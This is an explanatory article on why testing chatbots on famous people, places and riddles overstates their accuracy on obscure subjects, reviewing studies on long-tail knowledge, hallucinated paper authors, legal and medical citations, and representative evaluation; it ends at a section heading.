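# Why checking AI systems on famous examples overstates performance on ordinary cases

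## What is a spot check, and what would a representative test look like?

A spot check of an AI system is a small, informal test. The tester picks a few cases by hand, usually without a sampling plan or a fixed scoring rule, and judges the system by the results. Famous people, well-known places and old puzzles are convenient choices because the tester has to know the right answer to mark the response. These subjects also appear very often in the text chatbots learn from, so success on them may be weak evidence of how the system handles less familiar ones.

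Suppose a purchasing manager wants a chatbot to answer her colleagues' questions about the firm's suppliers. She tests it by asking why Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, what the capital of Australia is, and how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday (his horse is named Friday). It answers all three correctly, so she lets her colleagues use it. They ask it who owns a small packaging company in Slovenia and whether a certain valve maker still holds its safety certificate.

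The manager now knows that the system handles English, keeps to the point and can produce some correct facts. But her colleagues need to know how often it will be right about packaging companies and valve makers, and her spot check didn't measure that.

"Vibe-testing" is the closest thing to a spot check that researchers have studied. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) define it in *From Feelings to Metrics* as a practice in which people adapt both the prompts they try and the standards they use to judge the replies. Under this definition, the prompts don't have to be famous examples. If the manager had pasted in ten supplier questions from last month's email, she would still have run a spot check, and a much better one.

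### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, is at bottom a predictor of text. During training it runs through an enormous collection of writing, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure compares that prediction with the word that actually follows, then nudges the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the real word would have been a little more probable. Over trillions of repetitions the nudges add up to grammar, style and a great many facts. (Further training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.)

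A model learns facts from its training text. Canberra appears as the capital of Australia on many pages, in different wordings, and training on each one adjusts the parameters in roughly the same direction. The name of the Slovenian packaging company's owner may appear on only two pages, or on none, so the model has much less to learn it from.

Some subjects are mentioned far more often than others. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted country names in the public training data of the model OLMo 2. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million, a factor of about 65, even though Luxembourg is not an obscure country. A few names are very common and the vast majority are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law.

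The few subjects with very many mentions are the *head* of this distribution, and the many subjects with few mentions each are its *long tail*. The dividing line is a matter of choice, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition in the literature. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) rank subjects by popularity and add up the popularity from the top. The subjects that make up the first third of the total are the head, those that make up the next third are the "torso", and the rest are the tail. On the film database IMDb, with popularity measured by users' votes, this puts 767 titles in the head and about 7.5 million, over 99.9% of all titles, in the tail.

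Curie and Canberra are in the head and the valve maker is in the tail, at least on the general web. Badhe and colleagues point out that a fact that is rare on the general web can be basic knowledge in a specialised field. For example, every buyer of industrial valves may know the firm well.

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot count how often a subject appears in it. Instead, they use a *popularity proxy*, a measurable stand-in for that count. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses a subject's Wikipedia page views. The proxy might be the citation count for a scientific paper or the number of votes for a film.

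These proxies are rough. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with counts of actual mentions in an open training collection. Views tracked mentions well across all 2,000 subjects but hardly at all among the rarest. The set contained only the most and least mentioned subjects of each type, which probably makes the overall agreement look better than it would in a random sample. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found only modest agreement among three proxies: page views, mentions in Wikipedia's text, and the number of recorded facts that point to a subject. A proxy should be good enough to separate Curie from the valve maker, but it is not much use for deciding which of two valve makers is more obscure.

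### What can happen when a model answers

The manager asked her questions *closed-book*, meaning the model had to rely on what it learned in training and could not search the web or consult documents. Systems in use can often do both. If the firm connects the chatbot to its supplier database, the answer to a question about a certificate depends partly on lookup, and a closed-book test no longer measures the system that people will use.

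A closed-book answer can fail because the model never stored the fact or because it cannot produce the fact when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, call storing the fact *encoding* and producing it *recall*. In their example, a model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The model has stored the fact but does not recall it from the second question. To test encoding, they give the model the passage that leads up to the fact in its original source and check whether it can complete it. To test recall, they ask for the same fact in fresh wordings and from both directions. So a model could complete a sentence from the valve maker's own web page and still fail to answer a colleague's plain question about the firm.

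When a model cannot produce the fact, it may hallucinate or abstain. A *hallucination* is a false or invented statement presented as fact, such as a plausible but wrong name for the packaging company's owner. *Abstention* is declining to answer or admitting ignorance, such as "I have no reliable information about that company." If the model abstains, the manager's colleagues have to make a phone call to find out who the owner is, whereas an invented name could end up in a contract.

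Researchers count these outcomes in different ways, so a hallucination rate means little without its definition. Sun and colleagues sort replies to short questions into right, wrong and missing, and the three shares add up to 100%. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) ask for a paragraph about a subject, break it into small claims and check each against web pages. A paragraph with nine correct claims and one false one scores 90% on their lenient measure and zero on their strict one. The lenient measure also ignores abstentions, which the strict one counts as failures, so a model that declined nearly every question and got the rest right would score 100% on the lenient measure.

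The cowboy riddle raises a different problem, because popular riddles circulate on the web together with their solutions. A model can reach "Friday is the horse" by working out the puzzle or by *memorization*, which means storing training text or answers and reproducing them without reasoning. The answer alone does not show which it did. One way to find out is to use an *altered variant*, a known question with a detail changed so that the remembered answer no longer fits. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) have the cowboy leave on Monday instead. Three days after Friday is Monday, so there is no trick, and a model that still brings up the horse is responding to the riddle's familiar outline rather than its content.

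This matters for the riddle because someone who poses one usually wants to know whether the system can reason. It doesn't matter for the capital of Australia, since people don't work out a capital city by reasoning.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. For example, someone might have posted an accountancy exam and its answer key online before the developers collected their text. Contamination is a property of the data and doesn't imply that the model memorized the test, since a model can train on a leaked exam once and retain none of it. The term is used mostly for *benchmarks*, the published question sets developers use to compare their models.

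### Three claims that are easy to run together

The argument that checking a system on famous examples overstates its performance rests on three claims:

1. Accuracy falls as subjects become less familiar.
2. Models reproduce some famous answers from memory instead of working them out.
3. Testers pick more famous cases than users bring.

Each can hold without the others. A model might do very badly on obscure companies, and a tester who drew her questions from the firm's mailbox would find that out. A model might have memorized the cowboy riddle and still be as reliable on Slovenian packaging as on Marie Curie. Testers might ask only about celebrities, which would do no harm if the model did equally well on everybody and solved every puzzle without relying on memory.

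A spot check gives too high an estimate only if testers choose a larger share of famous cases than users bring, and either accuracy is lower on less familiar cases or memory raises the scores on famous puzzles. The size of the overestimate depends on how much the two shares differ and how much better the system scores on famous cases. The difference in shares is necessary because if users sent in the cowboy riddle as often as testers do, a memorized answer would serve them well and the score would be accurate.

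Experiments on models can show whether accuracy falls on ordinary cases and whether memorization contributes. Finding out what testers type and what users ask requires studying people.

### Typical items and typical requests

An *ordinary case* is one that is typical of a stated use, but "typical" can refer to items or to requests. Say the firm has 800 suppliers, and 20 of them attract most of the questions. The typical item is a small company, since a random draw from the supplier list will nearly always produce one, but the typical request is about one of the 20. If those 20 are large and well documented, the model may do much better on the typical request than on the typical supplier, and the manager's optimism would be less misplaced than it looks. Users ask about famous things too, so a test full of famous cases is not automatically skewed.

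Online shops have the same split. *Anatomy of the Long Tail*, by Goel, Broder and colleagues, describes retailers whose poor sellers make up most of the stock and together bring in a significant part of the revenue. According to figures in *An Analysis of Structured Data on the Web* (2012), tail titles drew only 13% of the ratings on Netflix, but 90% of its users had rated at least one. A system that failed only on the tail could handle most requests and still eventually fail nearly every user.

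There is less evidence about chatbots. Zhao and colleagues extracted proper names from one million real conversations and found that 52% of the names they kept had no Wikipedia page. The true share may be higher, because they dropped names if they could find no usable web pages for them. This is good evidence that users bring up obscure subjects, but it doesn't show how often people asked about each name. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* repeats Google's figure that about 15% of the searches it receives are new to it, but a new search can easily be a new question about a very famous person.

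When Sun and colleagues built their test, they found no existing question set that matched either what users ask or the distribution of facts in the world. Their own test takes equal numbers of questions from head, torso and tail. This is sensible for comparing the three groups, but the overall average doesn't measure performance on the typical item or the typical request.

### Drawing the test from real use

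A *representative evaluation* tests a system on cases drawn from, or weighted to match, those it will handle in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe an example from OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a uniform sample of user messages from past ChatGPT conversations, cut each conversation off after the sampled message, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. The usual safety tests rely on prompts that people write by hand or select for being difficult. Such prompts are good for finding rare failures, but they overstate how often a model fails in use. OpenAI's sample represents only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because it leaves out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments.

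Smaller organisations can do something similar. The company in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) built its test from in-house traffic of about 100,000 requests a month. Templates with a few details changed dominated that traffic, so a random sample matched real use but was full of near-duplicates. Selecting for variety made the sample less representative of what staff sent.

Statistical care cannot replace this step. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is more uncertain, and it covers only similar questions. With enough questions and a proper margin of error, the manager could generalise from her test to other laureates, capitals and riddles, but she would still have no estimate for suppliers.

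For a representative test, she might start with last quarter's supplier emails. She would pick some at random, decide beforehand what counts as right and how to score an "I don't know", and give the chatbot the same database access it will have in use. The test would still be an approximation, because her colleagues wrote those emails to a person and may ask a chatbot other things.

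## How much less accurate are models on obscure people, things and papers?

In closed-book tests, models usually answer far fewer questions correctly about obscure subjects than about famous ones. GPT-4 answered correctly about twice as often on famous subjects as on obscure ones. When researchers asked GPT-4o who wrote a scientific paper, it named most authors for the most cited papers and almost none for little-cited ones. A few results are less clear, mostly because of how testers treat a model that declines to answer or a statement that nobody can check.

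### The early measurements

Sun and colleagues ran an early large comparison, using the division into head, torso and tail described in the previous section. They generated 18,171 questions from templates, each asking for one attribute of one subject, such as the author of a book. They told the models to answer briefly and to reply "unsure" when not confident. The table gives GPT-4's results. The last two rows can be calculated from the first two.

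| GPT-4's replies | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| Wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| "Unsure" or empty | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| Correct, as a share of attempted answers | 63% | 63% | 54% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by half on tail subjects, but it also gave fewer wrong answers because it replied "unsure" much more often. Among the questions it attempted, accuracy fell only from 63% to 54%. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave more wrong answers on tail subjects, up from 30.3% to 38.6%, while its correct answers fell from 16.2% to 6.1%.

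These figures depend heavily on the prompt. When Sun and colleagues removed the "unsure" option, ChatGPT's rate of wrong answers rose by 13 percentage points in a hand-checked sample of 150 questions. Adding a solved example of the same kind of question to the prompt raised ChatGPT's correct answers on tail subjects from 9.5% to 15.4%, but also raised its wrong answers from 10.5% to 20.2%.

The drop also varied by topic. On films, GPT-4 scored 59% for the head, 55% for the torso and 11% for the tail. On books, it did slightly better on the torso than on the head. Some of its errors look like mix-ups with a better-known namesake. When asked who wrote the 1996 book *Choke*, for example, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who later wrote a famous novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods. Even on the most popular tenth of the head questions, GPT-4 was right only 46% of the time.

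*FActScore* (2023) tested whole biographies instead of short answers. Three systems each wrote about 183 people with Wikipedia pages, chosen to span levels of rarity, and human annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported between 42.5% and 71.5% of the claims, depending on the system. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) used the same rarity labels to test Llama 3.1 70B and found it substantially less precise on rare and very rare people than on frequently mentioned ones.

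Newer models still show the gap in long answers. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on popular subjects and from 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones. Its scores dropped slightly less than those of the smaller models in the same test.

### Naming the authors of 9,108 papers

The most detailed measurements come from Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*. They measured popularity by citation count, so they could divide papers much more finely than into head, torso and tail. From a random sample of about ten million records, they kept 1.92 million English-language journal and conference papers. The median paper had seven citations, and only about one in 780 had more than 1,024.

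They sampled up to 100 papers from this collection for each combination of eight scientific fields and 13 citation ranges, 9,108 in all. They then gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked them to name its authors.

A plain right-or-wrong mark would treat one missing co-author as a total failure, so Zhong and colleagues give partial credit:

error score = (false names + missing names) ÷ (correct names + false names + missing names)

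Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev wrote a paper, and the model answers "Ana, Ben, Carla, Erik". Erik is wrong and Dev is missing, which makes two errors among the five different names in the two lists, so the score is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. A perfect list scores 0 and a list with no correct names scores 1. Replacing a correct name with a wrong one counts as two errors, so the score is somewhat higher than the share of authors the model got wrong.

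For papers with at most two citations, all three models scored above 0.98. For the most cited papers, those with more than 4,096 citations, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.36 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.17. The appendix to the study gives figures for every range:

| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers | GPT-4o's error score | False names among those given, average of the three models |
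|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 0.99 | 98% |
| 3–4 | 7.2% | 0.98 | 97% |
| 5–8 | 9.7% | 0.99 | 98% |
| 9–16 | 12.0% | 0.97 | 95% |
| 17–32 | 12.9% | 0.97 | 94% |
| 33–64 | 10.7% | 0.96 | 93% |
| 65–128 | 6.4% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 0.93 | 86% |
| 257–512 | 1.0% | 0.87 | 80% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 0.82 | 70% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.1% | 0.73 | 58% |
| 2,049–4,096 | 0.03% | 0.63 | 48% |
| 4,097 or more | 0.01% | 0.36 | 24% |

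(For the GPT-4o column, GPT-4o compared its own answers with the true lists. A fixed name-matching program gave nearly the same results.)

Nearly all of the improvement is among the most cited papers. About 96% of the papers have 128 citations or fewer, and across that range GPT-4o's error score falls only from 0.99 to 0.94. Weighting each citation range by its number of papers gives GPT-4o an average error score of about 0.97, assuming the eight fields are typical of the rest. A tester who tried only landmark papers would see a score of about 0.36.

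Citation counts are correlated with other things that might make a paper easier or harder, so Zhong and colleagues checked several of them. After allowing for the number of authors, title length, year and field, they found each doubling of citations cut the odds of error by about a third. Rewording the prompt made little difference. The trend held in all eight fields, though their error scores differed. GPT-4o's average was 0.97 in materials science and 0.85 in physics.

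The models also tended to pad short author lists. For a paper with one author, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were false. When GPT-4o got at least one name right, it was more likely to miss authors later in the list, missing the first in 42% of cases and the tenth in 71%.

I would trust the shape of the curve more than the exact error scores. The prompt allowed only a list of names, so the models couldn't say that they didn't know. An error score of 0.99 doesn't mean that an ordinary assistant would volunteer false authors that often. The models also had no search tool, which would have made author lists easy to look up, and none of the three was its developer's newest model when the study appeared.

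### Recognising authors without being able to name them

A model may have stored information about a paper's authors (encoding) even if it can't name them (recall). To check for this, Zhong and colleagues turned the task into a multiple-choice test for GPT-4o. Each question offered the true author list and three false lists of the same length, with names drawn from the same field.

Guessing gives 25% on such a test, so the results were rescaled to make guessing 0 and a perfect result 1. GPT-4o scored 1 on the most cited papers and 0.79 on papers with at most two citations, where it could name almost nobody unaided.

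Random names from the same field may be too easy to rule out. In a harder version, each false list kept the true first author and replaced one other name with one of that author's collaborators. For single-author papers, the false options were three of the author's collaborators. The score for the least cited papers fell to 0.53, still well above guessing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly because they have difficulty producing the names, not because they completely lack the knowledge.

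However, a model could answer some questions in the harder test correctly without knowing anything about the paper. Each false list differs from the true list by one name, so with three or more authors, two false lists will often differ from each other by two names. The true list is then the one most similar to the other three, and a model could find it by comparing the options. GPT-4o may not have done this, but the test can't rule it out. The results are decent evidence that the model has some stored knowledge about obscure papers, but I wouldn't read 0.53 as the share of papers whose authors it knows.

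Multiple-choice tests can also understate a model's knowledge of obscure subjects when the wrong options are famous. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) kept the questions fixed and changed only how well known the wrong options were. Accuracy varied widely, because models tended to choose famous wrong answers over obscure right ones.

Zhong and colleagues also examined the hidden states of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes a question. The researchers fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict a paper's citation count from the hidden states just before the answer begins. The probe explained about 60% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), while a similar formula that used only the wording of the title explained 13%. So the hidden states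 contain a fairly good signal of how well known a paper is before the model writes any names.

To test whether this signal affects the answer, Zhong and colleagues took 50 papers per model that the model normally handled well and shifted its hidden states away from the pattern typical of correct answers. Qwen's error score rose from 10% to 70%, whereas random shifts of the same size raised it to between 30% and 48%. Shifting the hidden states the other way did not repair answers that were already wrong. The experiment was small and used two open models rather than the three that produced the main results. Still, it suggests that an "unsure" option might have turned many of the false names into abstentions, though they did not test this.

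### Is there a threshold at 1,000 citations?

A smaller study suggested that recall becomes almost word for word once a paper is famous enough. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, then checked all 100 references by hand and found that 19 of the papers did not exist.

For the other 81, Niimi used a program to rate how closely each generated reference matched the real one, with 1 meaning essentially identical. The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75) and were close to 1 above roughly 1,000 citations. On a fitted curve, the midpoint of the rise was near 100 citations.

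This seems to clash with the table above, where GPT-4o had an error score of 0.73 for papers with 1,025 to 2,048 citations, but the two studies chose their papers differently. Zhong and colleagues drew papers at random within each range, whereas GPT-4.1 picked its own, and a model asked for recommendations will tend to produce papers it can recall well. The median citation count in Niimi's sample was 818, against seven in the 1.92 million papers. Niimi also scored the whole reference, including title and year, so a reference with some wrong co-authors could still score fairly high. One published example with several false author names scored 0.80.

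The 1,000-citation figure describes the papers that one model recommended in one field. It is not a safe cutoff above which a user can trust any reference. Anyone who spot-checks a chatbot by asking it to suggest papers is also testing it only on papers it selected, and those seem to be famous ones.

### When popularity matters less

Both studies of papers asked for specific details. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead had models list everything they could about a subject in short factual statements, then compared the statements with reference material from Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents.

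They report two measures. *Precision* is the share of the model's statements that the reference material supports. *Coverage* is the share of facts in the reference material that the model states. They call the second measure recall, but I use "coverage" to avoid confusion with a model's ability to produce a stored fact.

For a side experiment on popularity, they divided subjects by the number of statements recorded about them in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. They sampled 200 subjects from each of three groups:

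| | Least popular 62% | Middle 33% | Most popular 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4, coverage | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coverage | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout, coverage | 9% | 9% | 9% |

DeepSeek V3.2 shows the usual pattern of doing better on popular subjects than on obscure ones, both in the share of known facts it covers and in the share of its statements that are supported. Llama 4 Scout's scores hardly differ between the two groups. GPT-5.4 covers more of the known facts about popular subjects, but a smaller share of its statements about them is supported.

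I don't think this shows that GPT-5.4 is less reliable on famous subjects. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones, so it encouraged longer lists with finer details for famous subjects. In a separate experiment that supports this explanation, Giordano and Razniewski changed the prompt to ask for more facts, and GPT-5.4's precision fell from 66% to between 52% and 55% while its coverage rose from 21% to 27%. The seven-point drop in the table is also small for samples of 500 statements, only just larger than chance could easily produce.

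An unsupported statement isn't necessarily false. In the main experiment, the reference material contradicted less than 5% of GPT-5.4's statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 28%. The automated judge checked each statement against only ten short passages. Ten passages can hold only a small part of what there is to say about a famous subject, so true but minor facts about famous subjects may fail the check more often.

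The same problem can hide errors about very obscure subjects. *LLMpedia* (2026) checked encyclopedia articles written by GPT-5 mini. Wikipedia confirmed 68% of the claims about subjects that have a Wikipedia page, while other web pages confirmed only 58% of the claims about subjects without one. Yet precision was about 98% for both groups, because *LLMpedia* excludes claims that nobody could verify when it calculates precision. Few pages could contradict a false claim about a small company, so a high precision score there is weak evidence that the articles are accurate.

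A model that declines to answer can also appear not to know the answer. When Giordano and Razniewski broke their results down by type of subject, GPT-5.4 had its lowest coverage on people, at 13.5%. It returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, twice as often as for any other type of subject. They suspect that safety training, not missing knowledge, caused the empty lists. But the models were far from consistent in declining. Given 100 subjects that do not exist, GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

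### Do models simply prefer famous names?

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choosing between two similar scientists lean toward the more famous one. Each of their 2,925 questions gave two names and a description that fitted both people, followed by one fact that ruled one of them out. In a simplified example, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model may still pick Einstein because he is so strongly associated with relativity.

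Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning. Gemini had helped write the questions, so its lead may not mean much. Hu and colleagues measured fame by combining each scientist's Wikipedia page views, page length and number of external links. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of the questions, and every model erred less often on those. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort erred on 8.2% of them, compared with 13.5% of the rest.

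This is evidence that models don't simply favor famous names, at least in this kind of question. It is still consistent with the finding that models do better on famous subjects, since all the models made fewer errors when at least one of the two scientists ranked in the top 1% for fame. A likely reason is that a model can rule out a famous candidate more easily because it has more facts about that person, though Hu and colleagues did not test this directly.

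Many of the errors occurred even though the model could recall the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort answered both of these simpler questions correctly in 53% of the cases where it got the original question wrong. When the researchers put the two scientists' profiles into the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

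The result seems to conflict with the finding that models favour well-known wrong options in multiple-choice tests. But the scientist questions paired people with very similar profiles and supplied a fact that determined the answer, whereas the other study varied how well known the wrong options were. Models may fall back on fame when they have little other information, but neither study tests that explanation.

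### How obscure is "obscure"?

What counts as unpopular also differs between the studies. Giordano and Razniewski included only subjects with a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata. The Slovenian packaging company from the previous section probably wouldn't qualify even for their least popular group. By contrast, more than a third of the papers that Zhong and colleagues collected had at most two citations.

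Whether a study finds a gap can depend on which levels of popularity it compares. If a researcher compared GPT-4o's error scores on papers with 2 and 60 citations, they would be about 0.99 and 0.96, and popularity would seem not to matter. Between papers with 600 and 6,000 citations, the score falls from about 0.82 to 0.36. Llama 4 Scout's flat 9% coverage may be a similar case, because the model produced too little about anything for an effect of fame to show.

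The choice of proxy for fame also matters. Citation counts measure attention from other researchers, while the number of Wikidata statements partly reflects how much work volunteers and automated imports have put into an entry. Zhong and colleagues tested their proxy, citation counts, by searching a public collection of training text for each paper's title and first author. Papers with at most two citations appeared 0.02 times on average, and those with more than 4,096 appeared 661 times. But when they capitalised the titles differently, the average for the most-cited papers fell from 661 to 18. Google hits were even less reliable. A paper called "Is this tragic or comic", with no citations, returned 49 million results because its title is an ordinary phrase.

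All of these proxies measure how popular the subject is, but a question can also be obscure because of what it asks. Sun and colleagues regrouped their general-knowledge questions by how common the requested attribute was and found no consistent difference in models' accuracy between common and rare attributes. They suggest that rare attributes are mostly recorded for famous subjects, which would offset the difficulty. Their test therefore can't show how a model handles an unusual question about an obscure subject, such as whether a small valve maker still holds its safety certificate.

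## Does the pattern hold in law, medicine, programming and other cultures?

The pattern mostly holds. Models make fewer errors about leading Supreme Court cases than about minor ones, and GPT-4o invented far fewer references on depression than on less familiar disorders. A model that matches names to encyclopedia entries scored 15 to 40 percentage points lower on rare subjects. The clearest exception is a medical coding task, in which the frequency of a concept made almost no difference. The evidence for programming and data analysis is thin and dates from 2024.

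### Law

In American law, a famous case is one that later judges keep citing, and it usually comes from the Supreme Court. Federal lawsuits normally start in one of 94 district courts, and 13 appeals courts sit between those and the Supreme Court. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 about them. On the pooled questions that could be checked against records, all four models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases.

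The results for individual questions are messier. These are GPT-4's error rates when the prompt included a few solved examples:

| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is the case's citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| What is a quotation from the opinion? | 85% | 64% | 74% |

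The first row makes fame look more important than it is. The prompt gave each case's citation, which includes the name of the series that printed the opinion. One series prints all the Supreme Court's opinions and only those, so a model could name that court without knowing the case. For the lower levels, it had to choose among 13 or 94 courts. A random guess would have been wrong 92% or 99% of the time, so GPT-4 did much better than chance at both. The Supreme Court has also had far fewer judges than the lower courts, which makes it easier to guess which judge wrote an opinion.

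In the last two rows, GPT-4 did worst on Supreme Court cases. Abstention may explain this, because Dahl and colleagues count a reply such as "I don't know" as free of hallucination. They report that abstentions were generally rare. But when they asked for a quotation without giving solved examples, GPT-4's error rate was 31% for Supreme Court cases and 0.1% for those from the other two levels. GPT-4 is unlikely to have quoted obscure district court opinions almost perfectly, so it probably declined most of those requests.

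Comparing only Supreme Court cases avoids most of these problems. Dahl and colleagues ranked the Court's cases by PageRank, a score that is higher when many cases cite a decision, especially if those cases are themselves much cited. Errors fell as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2 they fell sharply above the 90th percentile. The curve resembles the one for authors of academic papers, where nearly all the improvement was among the most cited.

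The models also made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 1969 and the most on the oldest and newest ones. A tester who chose *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) or *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) would be testing the models on their best period. But a court's prestige does not always predict how accurate the models are on its cases. Among the appeals courts, they did worst on the District of Columbia's, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

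All four of those models are now old, and the closest later studies don't compare error rates for famous and obscure cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight successive default models of free ChatGPT draft 92 legal documents, then checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.2% for the best GPT-4o version and 6.6% for GPT-5.1. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had been cited over 500 times. The lowest median for a GPT-4o version was 105, so GPT-4o did not achieve its low error rate by citing only famous cases.

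Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) come closer to testing ordinary cases in *LegalCiteBench*. They took 1,000 recent US opinions, described the legal problem in each, and asked 21 models which earlier cases the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. When a model failed, its answer nearly always named specific cases instead of expressing uncertainty. The task is very strict, since a competent lawyer might cite different cases from the judge. The benchmark also has no matching set of famous opinions, so it can't show how much obscurity contributed to the low scores.

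### Law in different places

A whole legal system can also be more or less familiar to a model. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, collected 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit posts, such as a landlord who won't return a deposit, and removed any sign of where they happened. They put each problem to three late-2024 models as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to name and summarise a relevant law, and lawyers looked up the text of the law.

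The models got the law at least partly wrong in 45% of replies for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. These rates include small slips, such as citing the wrong subsection. The rates for serious errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%. The models usually erred by misdescribing a real law or citing the wrong part of it, and they almost never invented one.

Curran and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that larger jurisdictions have more text about their laws online. Within Australia, replies citing the federal employment act were wrong 39% of the time, and all 32 replies citing the New South Wales tenancy act were wrong. Housing questions were also the hardest in Los Angeles and London, so the topic accounts for some of that difference.

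Population can't be the whole explanation either. England and Wales, which share a legal system, have more people than California, yet the models did worse on London. California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, and the replies for Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, compared with 78 for London. Each Californian code may therefore appear more often in training text, or the right law may be easier to find.

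Accuracy can depend more on the model than on the place. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models produced 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions, of which 53% were correct. GPT-5.4 was right 90% of the time and the weakest model 23%, a much wider gap than between the three cities. Without the same test on a larger legal system, it is unclear how much Colombia's lower profile reduces the models' accuracy.

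Checking citations against a database can also create a false gap, since obscure sources are the most likely to be missing from it. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same model-written text against two versions of a national registry of court decisions, built ten weeks apart. Between 15% and 21% of the models' citations seemed to be invented with the first version, but only 0.1% to 1.1% did with the second. A tester who can't find a small-town court ruling therefore shouldn't assume that the model made it up.

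### Medicine

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared three mental disorders. Major depression was the best known, binge eating disorder was in the middle, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, was the least known. They ranked the disorders by number of publications, number of clinical trials and public familiarity.

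In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each disorder, one general and one on digital treatments, and searched for every reference. The last row of this table combines their counts of invented and faulty references:

| | Major depression | Binge eating disorder | Body dysmorphic disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| References given | 68 | 60 | 48 |
| Invented | 6% | 28% | 29% |
| Real and free of errors | 60% | 43% | 21% |

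A researcher who tried GPT-4o on depression would have seen one invented reference in 17. On each of the two lesser-known disorders, more than one in four references were invented. The rates for those two disorders were nearly the same, but references on body dysmorphic disorder contained more errors even when the publication was real.

The effect of asking for a narrower review varied by topic. On binge eating, 46% of references in the specialised review were invented, compared with 17% in the general one. On body dysmorphic disorder, the specialised review had the lower rate, 24% compared with 32%.

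These results come from only six reviews, one for each combination of disorder and review type. References in the same review are not independent, because a model that starts on a poorly documented theme may invent several in a row. Linardon and colleagues' statistical tests treat them as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The gap between depression and the other two disorders is large enough to take seriously, but measuring it well would require more reviews of each disorder.

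### Why did common medical concepts not help?

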